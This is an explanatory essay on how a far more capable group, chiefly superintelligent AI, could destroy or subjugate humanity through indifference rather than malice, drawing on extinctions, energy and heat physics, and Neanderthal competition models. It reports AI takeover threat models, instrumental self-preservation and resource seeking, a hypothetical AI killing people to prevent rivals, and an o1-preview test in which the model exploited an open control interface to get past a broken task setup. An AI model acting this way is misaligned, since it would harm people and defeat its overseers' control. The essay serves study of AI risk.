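# How a far more capable group can destroy or subjugate a weaker one without hostility

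## The claim and the comparisons used to make it

A population can wipe out a weaker one, or come to rule it, without wishing it any harm. People have done this to many animals by clearing their habitat or hunting them for fur and meat. Since the early 2000s, several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than people could treat humanity the same way. Similar questions arise about competing species, human societies of unequal power and visitors from other planets.

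In *The Singularity Controversy*, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016) reviewed years of debate about AI and concluded that nearly every informed author sees the danger in indifference rather than the malice familiar from films. Indifference here means giving another group's welfare no weight. If these authors are right, a machine could be dangerous even if it had no reason to hate us.

### The premises

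The argument is a conditional about two populations, a stronger group and a weaker group.

1. Capability: the stronger group can reach its goals against the weaker group's resistance.
2. Indifference: the stronger group gives the weaker group's welfare no weight.
3. Conflict: the stronger group's projects use up or disturb what the weaker group needs.
4. No obstacle: nothing else stops the stronger group, whether a third party, a rule it obeys or a benefit it would lose by going ahead.
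5. Therefore the weaker group dies out or loses control of its future.

The conclusion follows from the four premises only if the conflict affects something the whole weaker group depends on. A project that takes a tenth of the group's land may only shrink the group. The main disagreement is over whether the four premises are ever all true at once. For example, a stronger group might care nothing for its neighbours and also want nothing they have.

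Some notation makes the logic plainer. Let G be what the stronger group gains from a project, C everything the project costs it (including any fighting and any lost trade), H the harm to the weaker group, and w the weight the stronger group gives to that harm. The stronger group goes ahead when

G − C > w × H.

Capability and the lack of other obstacles keep C low. Conflict means that some projects with a positive G also have a very large H. Indifference sets w to zero, so H does not affect the decision however large it is, and even a trivial gain is enough. An indifferent group also would not give up anything extra for a harmless version of the same project.

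AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* contains a version specific to machines. On this argument, people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and nobody will work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. The systems will be highly competent, so they will gain the power to achieve their goals and will steer the future against human interests. The objections it records include that competence may not beat every other kind of advantage, and that the reasoning seems to apply equally to corporations, which have not destroyed anyone's future on this scale. A defender can reply that corporations need workers and customers and answer to courts, so the premise that they face no obstacle is false. The defender must then show that AI systems would escape comparable restraints.

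### Motives and outcomes

A hostile group wants the weaker group to suffer or die (a negative w in the notation). *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that released poison in the Tokyo subway in 1995 to bring about the end of the world, killing 13 people. A hostile group will accept losses to do harm. It also has a reason to hunt down survivors, which an indifferent group lacks unless the survivors are in its way or have something it can use.

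An indifferent group can still kill deliberately and with careful planning. Eden mentions the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction though nobody "sought to exterminate" it. The hunters meant to kill each animal, but they had no wish to end the species and no concern that they might. Their case counts as indifference, as does that of ants killed by the building of a motorway, although the ants die as a by-product and the mink died because their bodies were useful.

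A reckless group handles risk badly, but it may care a good deal about the people it endangers. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine researchers who publish an AI system with biological skills to speed up research and perhaps save lives, although someone else could use it to make weapons. Better information might stop such a team, but it would not stop an indifferent group, which may already know exactly what will happen.

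Slight care is a very small positive weight, w. In his June 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist Sam Harris observed that people sometimes take pains to step over ants on the pavement. Here w × H outweighs the trouble of taking a longer stride, but it would not outweigh the trouble of moving a building site.

The examples also differ in outcome. The sea mink is extinct, while farmed pigs, Eden's other example, are alive in large numbers but kept in cramped cages because people like bacon. The pigs are subjugated, meaning that they survive without control over their own future, whether or not anyone intended it. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopia, as well as extinction, as an existential catastrophe, meaning one from which humanity could not recover. They add that people might gradually hand power to AI systems under competitive pressure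 to automate, without any machine seizing it. A takeover, in which AI systems gain effectively all power against their makers' intentions, is therefore only one way subjugation could happen. Samuel Butler described a gentler way in an 1863 essay, with machines keeping people much as people keep domestic animals.

### Why AI might fit the premises

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building it with present methods, includes military and economic ability in its definition. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) uses the board game Go as a precedent for how far AI might surpass people. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. Speed alone could produce a gap. Harris imagines a machine no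 smarter than a team of university researchers but a million times faster. It would do about 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week.

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has objected that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), responds by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees either, yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. Russell's answer succeeds because the capability premise concerns who prevails when goals conflict, which doesn't require a ranking of minds.

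Another reply is that such a capable mind would also be good. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car. Making it a better driver will not cause it to start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

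The hope that intelligence brings goodness rests on several assumptions, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. Moral claims must be true or false, reason must be able to discover which, and the true ones must favour people. A machine that knows the true ones must also choose to act on them, and human sociopaths, who understand morality, often do not. Philosophers disagree most about this last assumption. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, challenged the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) to say which part of the case for AI risk he denied. Yudkowsky included the falsity of moral internalism in his summary of orthogonality. Moral internalism is roughly the view that recognising a moral truth already moves one to act on it. Caplan found the wording full of jargon but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

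Orthogonality is a thesis about what is possible, so it does not show that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people, or even that it probably would. Judging that requires looking at how people build the machines and at the chance that an AI will be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its makers intended. In Bostrom's 2003 example, which Eden quotes, a well-meaning team mistakenly gives a superintelligence the top goal of manufacturing paperclips, and the machine turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

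Russell traces the problem to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers specify a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. Anything the engineers leave out gets no weight. The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society without understanding the trouble it was causing people. Russell replies that it may understand the trouble perfectly well, but that human problems missing from its objective are "none of its concern". This is a good answer for a machine with an explicit objective. Engineers do not write out the goals of today's language models in that way, and how much weight these models give to people has to be tested by experiment.

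The main support for the conflict premise is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give reasons to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A machine that is switched off cannot pursue its goal, and a machine with more energy, materials and computing power can usually pursue it further. So a machine that plans ahead has a reason to stay running and acquire resources, whatever its goal. Russell quips that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, an interview with 80,000 Hours.

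In a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a biologist objected to Stephen Hawking that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection have shaped them to reproduce, and an AI has no such history. Hawking granted that a designed mind could in principle have any goals. But he credited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with the point that an extremely intelligent AI would probably gather resources anyway, as a step towards whatever goal it had, and that this "can cause problems for humans whose resources get taken away". *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, a post by the physicist Max Tegmark (2015), contains Hawking's full answers.

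Eden cautions that Omohundro's argument covers only a restricted class of machines, such as those that improve themselves and maximise some measure of utility, and only under certain conditions, such as free-market competition. A machine can also have a reason to acquire resources without wanting an unlimited amount. One that wants to deliver a single cup of coffee, for example, may need very little. Instrumental convergence makes conflict more likely, but it does not determine how much a given machine would take or from whom.

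### From Wells's ants to Russell's gorillas

Most people meet the argument through a comparison with animals, and the best-known comparisons are older than computers. H. G. Wells opens *The War of the Worlds* (1898) with Martians studying humanity as a man with a microscope might study the creatures that "swarm and multiply in a drop of water". People go about their affairs in complete confidence, and Wells adds that the infusoria (an old name for microscopic pond life) may do the same. The image is an extreme illustration of the capability premise, because the weaker group does not know that a stronger one exists.

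The comparison to ants comes late in the book, when an artilleryman in hiding tells the narrator that the invasion "never was a war, any more than there's war between man and ants". Ants build their cities and have their wars and revolutions until people want them out of the way, "and then they go out of the way". Those lines contain all four premises. The narrator adds that people are "eatable ants", since the Martians feed on them. The artilleryman then predicts that the Martians will cage people, breed them carefully and teach some to do tricks as pets, which is subjugation. He plans to live in the London drains because he expects the Martians not to hunt harmless vermin once they have all they want. He is betting that the conflict premise won't hold for anyone who keeps out of sight.

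Wells's Martians have a motive that later versions of the comparison often omit. Their planet is cooling, so they look at the warmer earth with "envious eyes" and plan the invasion for years. But their aim is to take the planet, and Wells calls their minds "cool and unsympathetic", which is closer to indifference than to hatred of humans.

In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) made the claim without comparing humans to animals. He wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but that you are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The sentence combines indifference with the most extreme conflict possible, because the contested resource is the human body. He later restated the point to Caplan in economic terms, saying that leaving a person alive has an opportunity cost for a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

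Hawking, who had earlier likened a visit from aliens to Columbus's arrival in the Americas, revived the ant comparison in October 2015, in the same Reddit session. A teacher of AI had asked how to deal with students who thought the danger was evil robots. Hawking replied that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He added that you are probably not an ant-hater, but if you are in charge of a hydroelectric project and there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". CNN's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) quoted the passage the same week, and an extract in the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) shows that he used it again in his last book. The comparison illustrates both indifference and by-product conflict, since the engineers want the valley and have no use for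 the ants. Hawking also made the project a green one, so the harm does not depend on the stronger group having a bad goal.

In a 2016 talk, Harris said that people do not hate ants or go out of their way to harm them, but that when ants seriously interfere with a human goal, such as constructing a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm". He worries that machines could come to treat people with similar disregard "whether they're conscious or not". The premises could be true of a machine that had no feelings about humanity, or no feelings at all.

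Russell's gorilla problem takes the weaker group's point of view. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) joked about gorillas holding a meeting to decide whether it had been a good idea for their ancestors to produce something more intelligent than themselves, and concluding that it was a terrible one. The economist Edoardo Campanella (2024) writes in *Which AI Risks Matter?* that the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human line around ten million years ago, purely by chance. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, quoted by 80,000 Hours, Russell defined the problem as whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines with substantially greater intelligence".

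The gorilla comparison mainly illustrates the capability premise and the second half of the conclusion. Gorillas still exist, but their habitat and survival depend on what people decide to do. Unlike in the comparisons with ants and pond creatures, the weaker group's own line produced the stronger one. Gorillas' ancestors had no say in this, but people can choose whether to build a machine and what sort to build.

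## Harm from taking land, energy and materials

The conflict premise holds only if some physical process leads from the stronger group's project to the deaths of bystanders. The simplest such process is taking land. Suppose that machines have factories and power plants on 1% of the earth's land and double that area every year. People near the sites have to leave, but for several years they have plenty of room elsewhere. The machines hold 32% of the land after five years and 64% after six, so by then they are building on farmland. They run out of land during the seventh year, and people starve because their fields are gone. Nearly all the harm comes in the last two or three doublings, so a long period with little harm at the start is poor evidence that the project is safe.

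The machines might also use the living things on that land, since forests, crops and animals store carbon and chemical energy. An indifferent group can take energy from both the sun and the biosphere, and a forest is worth taking whenever it holds more energy than is needed to collect it. This holds even though the biosphere has very little energy compared with the sun, a common reason for thinking that a capable machine would not bother with it. The same comparison applies to human bodies, the extreme case in Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms. A few people scattered over poor land might take more energy to collect than their bodies contain and so escape for a long time, but they could not escape a change in the sunlight or temperature of the whole planet.

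### The price of sunlight

A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of collectors around a star that captures nearly all its light. If machines built one closer to the sun than the earth is, the earth would go dark, plants would stop growing and the animals that depend on them would starve. The earth would also freeze if the machines stored the energy or beamed it elsewhere. If the collectors instead gave off their waste heat evenly in all directions, the earth would still receive about as much energy as before, but as infrared radiation, which plants cannot use to grow.

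Some optimists about AI reply that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would have no use for the earth's small share. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out how small the share is. At the earth's distance d, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². The earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. With R = 6.4 million metres and d = 150 billion metres, the fraction it intercepts is

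πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Leaving a gap in the shell for the earth would thus reduce the machines' income by about one part in two billion. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune is $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not give you $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. He might spend that much on something, but mainly because he wanted it rather than because he was rich. In the notation used earlier, G is tiny here, but w is zero.

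Keeping only human bodies going would be cheaper still. A body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. The earth intercepts roughly 170 million gigawatts, some 200,000 times as much. On Arnault's scale the price of humanity falls from $77 to about 0.04 cents. (This counts only the energy that bodies burn. Crops store a small part of the light that falls on them, so growing the food in fields takes far more.)

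Yudkowsky uses the 800 gigawatts to argue that the size of the solar system is irrelevant. If engineers could make a machine want people to live, the sunlight falling on the earth would be more than enough, and if they can't, more sunlight elsewhere does not help. This is a sound reply to anyone who relies on size alone. It leaves open whether a machine might care slightly about people, in which case it could matter a great deal that sparing them takes so little energy, and whether people could offer something in exchange.

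### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, and a planet can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. In balance, the energy coming in equals the energy going out:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = σT⁴.

Here S is the strength of sunlight at the top of the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre) and A is the fraction of it that the planet reflects (0.3). Q is the heat from industry per square metre of the planet's surface, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) and T is the planet's effective temperature, at which it radiates to space. The 4 appears because the planet's surface area is four times the area of the disc on which it catches sunlight.

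With no industry, the earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre and T is 255 kelvin (K), or −18 °C. The surface is warmer, at about 288 K, because the atmosphere traps heat. If industry gave off as much heat as the earth absorbs from the sun, the left side would double and T would rise by a factor of 2^¼, or 1.19, to 303 K. If the atmosphere still trapped heat in the same proportion, the average surface temperature would rise to about 342 K, or 69 °C.

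Much less heat than this would be deadly. In *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024), the physicists Balbi and Lingam used a version of the equation to estimate how long a planet stays habitable when its inhabitants' energy use keeps growing. The table applies their formula to the three danger points they took from earlier research, starting from human energy use in 2022, which produced about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre.

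| Warming | Likely result | Heat needed (watts per square metre) | Multiple of 2022 energy use | Time at 2% growth a year | Time if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 K | Collapse of biodiversity, if the warming is rapid | 20 | 500 | 320 years | 9 years |
| 12 K | Much of the earth too hot for people and most other mammals | 42 | 1,000 | 350 years | 10 years |
| 42 K | Gradual loss of the planet's water | 172 | 4,300 | 420 years | 12 years |

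Energy use has grown by about 2% a year since the industrial revolution. Balbi and Lingam find that even at 1%, waste heat would make a planet like the earth uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of growth. Better engineering would only delay this. At 2% growth, cutting the waste heat from every process by nine-tenths would add about 116 years.

Solar power on the ground does less damage, because much of the light would have warmed the earth anyway. But dark panels absorb light that the ground would otherwise reflect. By the same formula, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 K and leave no land for farming.

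The model uses a single equation for a whole planet. It leaves out changes in the atmosphere that would probably add to the warming, so Balbi and Lingam regard their temperatures as underestimates. The assumption that growth continues is more doubtful. They mention that a technological species might slow down, collapse or expand into space instead, and one that needs a cool planet has strong reason to change course. Machines might tolerate more heat than people do, but they would also have some reason to avoid it, because engines work less well in hot surroundings. An engine whose hot side is at 600 K can turn at most 52% of its heat into work when the surroundings are at 288 K, and 43% at 342 K. An indifferent group might therefore move its industry into space, but only when its own gains outweighed the effort, which could be long after people had begun to die.

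Energy use currently does far more harm through greenhouse gases than through direct heat. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the atmosphere trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times the direct heat. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the standard list of threatened species, projects in *Emperor penguin and Antarctic fur seal now Endangered due to climate change* (2026) that changes in sea ice will halve the emperor penguin population by the 2080s. The people whose power stations and cars cause the warming mostly live thousands of kilometres away and want nothing that the penguins have.

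### Killing to prevent a rival

An indifferent superintelligence could have a second reason to kill people, unrelated to the resources they use. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, which might threaten the first. Killing people early may be easier than defending every factory against whatever they build next.

This reason is strategic because the deaths are part of the plan, as they were for the hunters of the sea mink, rather than a by-product of another project. It also matters earlier. A rival is most dangerous while the first machine is still insecure, whereas competition for land and sunlight becomes deadly only once the machines' industry is enormous.

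Preventing rivals is a stronger reason for a machine to subjugate people than to kill them all. The machine would have to stop people from building a rival, and seizing the chip factories and data centres might be enough. It would kill everyone only if that were easier or more certain to work, and only once it no longer needed people to keep the power on. If it got so far ahead that no newcomer could catch up, it would no longer have this strategic reason, but it would still compete with people for resources.

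### Whether the appetite has a limit

The argument about sunlight assumes that the stronger group always wants more. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2018), makes this assumption explicit in a mathematical model. It uses the jungle economy of the economists Piccione and Rubinstein, in which agents can take everything from anyone weaker instead of trading voluntarily. Gans adds an AI stronger than every person. If the AI would still gain from one more unit of resources when it already had everything else, the only equilibrium is that it takes everything. If it has enough before that point, it leaves something for people.

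An AI with a narrow goal may still keep seeking more resources. A paperclip factory has no use for timber, but Gans assumes the AI can invest in learning to use other materials, and it continues as long as each unit invested yields more than one usable unit. A finite target may not limit its use of resources either. Gans repeats Bostrom's argument that a machine told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check. A machine designed to stop at 99.9% certainty would not have this reason to continue, because the argument assumes that the machine values every increase in certainty.

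Gaining strength also takes resources, and Gans shows that this can protect some people. Suppose that everyone owns the same amount, that all property together is worth 1, and that an AI of strength y can rob the weakest fraction y of the population. If reaching strength y takes resources worth y², the AI's net gain is y − y², which is largest at y = ½. The AI therefore robs the weaker half and leaves the stronger half alone, even though it is indifferent to both. If reaching strength y takes only 0.4y², the net gain keeps rising up to y = 1 and the AI takes everything. In general, it takes everything if the next person's property is always worth more than the extra resources needed to become strong enough to seize it. The model assumes that people can't form coalitions, so the AI only has to be stronger than each individual. This makes conquest look easier than it would be against a state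 with an army.

Gans then gives a reason why even a paperclip maximiser might not seek power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building specialist AIs with goals of their own, and that to gain power it must build one that specialises in gaining power. That specialist would be stronger than the AI that built it and would take its resources along with everyone else's, leaving the paperclip maximiser with no paperclips. The maximiser therefore faces the same problem with the specialist that people face with AI. It avoids this problem by never building the specialist, so it remains weak and gets its materials by trade.

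The result depends heavily on the assumption about specialists. Gans acknowledges that an AI that could improve itself while keeping its original goals would again be dangerous, and that a superintelligence might be better than people at giving the right goals to the AIs it creates. The model also omits the possibility that an AI could gain power by running more copies of itself, all with the same goal. And people may give an AI power by connecting it to weapons or letting it run a company, in which case it doesn't need to build anything.

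Yudkowsky concedes that his case implicitly assumes that at least one superintelligence will want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. To answer people who hope for an "easygoing" AI, he points to a test of o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, but a bug had kept the program from starting. It scanned the network, found a control interface that the testers had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky argues that training that rewards a model for solving hard problems also rewards this kind of persistence, and that companies want such models.

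The model found an unexpected route to a fixed target, and it needed nothing more once it had the text. The episode is good evidence that a capable system may get round obstacles that its makers rely on, but weak evidence that such a system would seek ever more energy.

Yudkowsky has a better argument, based on selection. If OpenAI built an AI that left to live off a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, a competitor would carry on. Even if many superintelligences wanted little energy, a single one that wanted far more would be enough to take the sunlight. The others might stop it, since they need some sunlight too, but they would have to be strong enough and act in time.

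Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might find it easiest to build an energetic servant, which would undo the lazy AI's restraint. Gans's AI refuses to build a powerful servant because it expects to lose control of it, whereas Yudkowsky's expects the servant to obey. If superintelligences can reliably give other AIs the goals they choose, the protection Gans describes fails.

A group that wanted only a limited amount of energy could still wreck the biosphere if it used that energy on the earth's surface. The heat that would warm the earth by 6 K is about one part in 37 billion of the sun's output. The sunlight argument applies only to a machine that wants practically the whole output of a star, whereas any large industry on the earth's surface could do harm through the land it takes and the heat it releases.

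### What has driven species extinct

The effects of human expansion on other species provide evidence for parts of this argument. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), the main international body that assesses the state of nature, ranked the causes of damage to nature since 1970. According to the European Commission's summary of the findings, changes in land use did the most harm on land and in fresh water, followed by direct exploitation (harvesting, logging, hunting and fishing). In the sea, direct exploitation did the most harm.

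Jaureguiberry, Titeux and colleagues (2022), in *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss*, tested the ranking statistically, using 163 studies that each compared at least two causes. Changes in land and sea use again came first and exploitation second, but the difference between them was not statistically significant. Pollution was third, and climate change and invasive species had done significantly less harm than the top two. Nearly 30% of the comparisons contradicted the overall order, so the ranking is a poor guide to any one place or species.

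Changes in land use mostly kill other species as a side effect, as when construction kills the ants on a building site, while fishing and hunting kill on purpose, as with the sea mink. Logging kills trees on purpose and whatever lives in them as a side effect. Since the top two causes rank so close together, deliberate killing for use accounts for about as much of the harm people do to other species as side effects do.

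*2026: IUCN lists 15 more animal species as extinct* (Fräßdorf, 2026) includes a snail whose case closely resembles Hawking's flooded anthill. *Travunijana tribunicae* lived in springs in Bosnia and Herzegovina that a reservoir flooded in 1967, and nobody has recorded it since. Another snail on the list probably disappeared near Graz in Austria after a road tunnel was built. A third, Parreys' thermal snail, lived only in Lake Pețea, a Romanian lake fed by warm springs. People pumped out so much groundwater that the lake almost dried up in 2014, and the last captive snail died in 2016. Each of these species is known from a single small area, so a local project could affect everything it depended on.

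IUCN's July 2026 list covers 175,909 species, of which 49,505 (28%) are threatened with extinction (Nitnaware, 2026, *Desert rain frog, over half of molluscs pushed towards extinction*). The share among all species could be quite different, because assessors have examined only a small minority of known species. They have assessed every known bird species, and IUCN counts 1,256 of those 11,185 as threatened, mainly by farming and logging.

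The clearest recent case of harm as a side effect is at hydrothermal vents, which are hot springs on the ocean floor. Companies want the minerals there, and mining throws up clouds of sediment that can smother the animals. IUCN (2026) considers 125 of the 201 mollusc species found only at these vents to be at risk from the "potential impacts" of mining, so the figure is a forecast and not a count of losses. More than 30 vent species are safe for now because they live in protected areas where mining is not allowed, so the fourth premise is false for them.

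Taking land and resources explains past extinctions less well than it explains present threats. *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows* (Stolte, 2025) describes a 2025 study by Kristen Saban and John Wiens of 912 plant and animal species that died out over the last 500 years. Most lived on islands, where invasive species were the most common cause of extinction. Most species now at risk live on continents and are threatened by habitat destruction. Saban and Wiens conclude that past losses are a weak guide to which groups are in danger today. *A slowdown, not salvation* (Mongabay, 2025) reports that they also found that extinctions from habitat loss have increased over time, while those from overharvesting and invasive species have declined.

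The same research suggests that a stronger group's growth does not always wipe out everything around it. Extinctions among plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago and have since slowed, although the human population and economy have grown enormously. Wiens and Saban (2025), in *Recent extinctions of plant and animal genera are rare, localized, and decelerated*, counted 102 lost genera (groups of closely related species), most of them mammals and birds. Habitat loss can take a long time to drive a species extinct, so some extinctions may be still to come. Wiens also attributes part of the slowdown to people who work to save species, so a group as powerful as humanity but wholly indifferent to other animals would probably do more harm than humanity has.

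People who came to the islands often had no use for the resources that the lost species depended on. But they brought rats, pigs and goats, which ate the native species or competed with them for food.

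## Displacement by a better competitor

Ecologists call it competitive exclusion when one population disappears because another, such as goats newly brought to an island, uses the same limited resources better. Unlike flooding a valley or shading a planet, it requires no decision. In the notation used earlier, no one compares G with w × H, and the better competitor may not know that the weaker population exists.

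### The competition equations

The standard model bears the names of Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals by modern humans*, start from this version of it:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (1 − (N₁ + b₁₂N₂)/M₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (1 − (N₂ + b₂₁N₁)/M₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and dN/dt is the rate at which each one changes. The growth rate of a population that is small and has the territory to itself is r. The carrying capacity M is the number of individuals the territory can support when the other population is absent. The overlap b₂₁ is the effect of one member of population 1 on population 2, relative to the effect of one more member of population 2. It is 1 if each member of population 1 uses up as much of what population 2 needs as a member of population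 2 does, and 0 if it uses up none of it. The overlap b₁₂ measures the effect of population 2 on population 1 in the same way.

Suppose a territory can support 1,000 of the better competitor or 500 of the weaker population, and the overlap is 0.8 both ways. Once the better competitor has filled the territory, its 1,000 members use as much of what the weaker population needs as 800 of the weaker population would, but there is only enough for 500. The last bracket in the second equation is then 1 − 800/500 = −0.6, so the weaker population shrinks however few of its members are left. If r₂ is 2% a year, the weaker population shrinks by 1.2% a year and halves about every 58 years until it reaches zero.

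With an overlap of 0.4, the same 1,000 use only as much as 400 of the weaker population would, which leaves room for some survivors. Both populations stop changing when

N₁ = (M₁ − b₁₂M₂)/(1 − b₁₂b₂₁) = (1,000 − 200)/0.84 ≈ 952

N₂ = (M₂ − b₂₁M₁)/(1 − b₁₂b₂₁) = (500 − 400)/0.84 ≈ 119.

The weaker population persists, though at less than a quarter of its former size.

In this example, the weaker population dies out if b₂₁ × M₁ is at least as large as M₂, which happens when the overlap is 0.5 or more. The growth rates affect only how long this takes. Starting numbers don't change the outcome. At an overlap of 0.8, a handful of newcomers among 500 residents would multiply until they replaced the residents. Overlap in needs matters as much as strength. If two populations need exactly the same things, one with a carrying capacity of 501 will replace one with a capacity of 500, but at an overlap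 of 0.4 the weaker population survives even against a competitor with twice its capacity.

No term in the equations represents hostility or fighting ability. But the overlap b₂₁ measures all the harm that one population does to the other's growth, whether by killing its members or by taking its food. The model therefore proves that a population can disappear without anyone wishing it harm, but it can't show that a particular population disappeared that way.

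### Why the Neanderthals disappeared

Neanderthals had lived in Europe for some 300,000 years or more when modern humans arrived about 45,000 years ago. The Neanderthals disappeared within roughly 5,000 years. In *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008) combined archaeological evidence with simulations of the ice-age climate and found that the two species needed much the same conditions and resources.

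The modern humans who arrived in Neanderthal territory may at first have been few, which makes it harder to explain the Neanderthals' extinction by competition. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki, 2016) addresses this by adding culture to the competition equations. In the model, larger populations invent more, and better tools and skills let the land support more people, so a population can settle at either a large size with a high level of culture or a small size with a low one. A small group with a high level of culture can displace a larger group with a low one, even if the two are equally intelligent. This is more likely if populations grow faster than culture changes.

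Wakano and colleagues extended the model to groups spreading across a continent. They considered two species with identical abilities, one of which happens to have a higher level of culture. The species with more culture still excludes the other if their overlap is greater than the ratio of the low carrying capacity to the high one, so the capacities of 1,000 and 500 in the example above could belong to two equally clever populations. In the paper's simulations, modern humans first spread thinly among the Neanderthals, and the two species coexist for a long time unless the overlap is extremely high. Even after this long coexistence, a second wave driven by the difference in culture may push the Neanderthals out.

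Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, modelled the replacement of Neanderthals by modern humans without giving either species any advantage. In their model, Europe has a fixed number of places for bands of hunter-gatherers. At each step, one band dies out at random and a copy of another band takes its place, regardless of species. Occasionally a band from Africa gets a chance to settle. The two species do not interbreed.

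The Neanderthals still lose, because new bands of modern humans can arrive from Africa after earlier ones die out, whereas Neanderthal extinction is permanent. Suppose that Europe holds 100 bands, and that when a band from Africa settles, the chance that its descendants will eventually occupy the whole continent is only 1%. After 300 independent arrivals, the chance that all have failed is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

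Kolodny and Feldman checked whether this would take a realistic amount of time, assuming that the species overlapped for 12,000 years. With 5,000 individuals in bands of 50, the dates rule out their model only if a territory changed hands less than about once in 500 years. When they modeled migration in both directions, with ten times as many bands in Africa as in Europe and equal numbers of migrants each way, the Neanderthals won only about one time in ten. They offer the model as a baseline that any explanation based on human superiority has to improve on, and don't claim that the species were in fact equal.

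The model gives neither population an advantage, but it still assumes that their needs overlap completely, because no band can live in a place that another band occupies. It is therefore not evidence that populations with different needs replace each other by chance.

Timmermann (2020), in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction*, reached a different conclusion with a more detailed simulation, in which both species migrate through a rapidly changing ice-age climate, compete for the same food and occasionally interbreed. Timmermann could switch each process on or off. ZME Science reported that in realistic runs, the Neanderthals died out only when modern humans had an advantage in exploiting resources. In a press release from the IBS Center for Climate Physics, Timmermann called the event "the first major extinction caused by our own species".

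That is too confident. Timmermann showed which settings of one model reproduce the extinction, but Kolodny and Feldman's much simpler model, without those settings, fits the dates as well. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019) found in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity* that competition may not have been needed at all. Neanderthal populations were already small, and inbreeding, bad luck and Allee effects (the troubles of very small groups, such as finding a mate) might have been enough to wipe them out. The date of a disappearance is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

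The models also can't show how much killing there was. Feldman, who worked on both the cultural model and the model of pure chance, said in Stanford University's *Human culture, not smarts, may have overwhelmed Neanderthals, say Stanford researchers* (2016) that there was "presumably" a lot of violence, since a hand axe can be a weapon as well as a tool, but his equations would be the same with or without it. *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP*, a study of where Neanderthals could have lived, notes that researchers have not substantiated direct confrontations between the species. The disappearance of the Neanderthals may therefore be an example of harm without hostility, but it can't serve as proof of it.

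Interbreeding also raises doubt about whether Neanderthals died out in the ordinary sense. Traces in modern human genomes show that it happened, but the models of Wakano and colleagues and of Kolodny and Feldman leave it out. In Amadei, Lin and Fattorini's *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025), small groups of modern humans keep joining Neanderthal populations and having children with them, which replaces nearly all the Neanderthal genes over 10,000 to 30,000 years. If this is what happened, Neanderthals could have disappeared without any community starving or falling to an enemy, and the last of them have living descendants.

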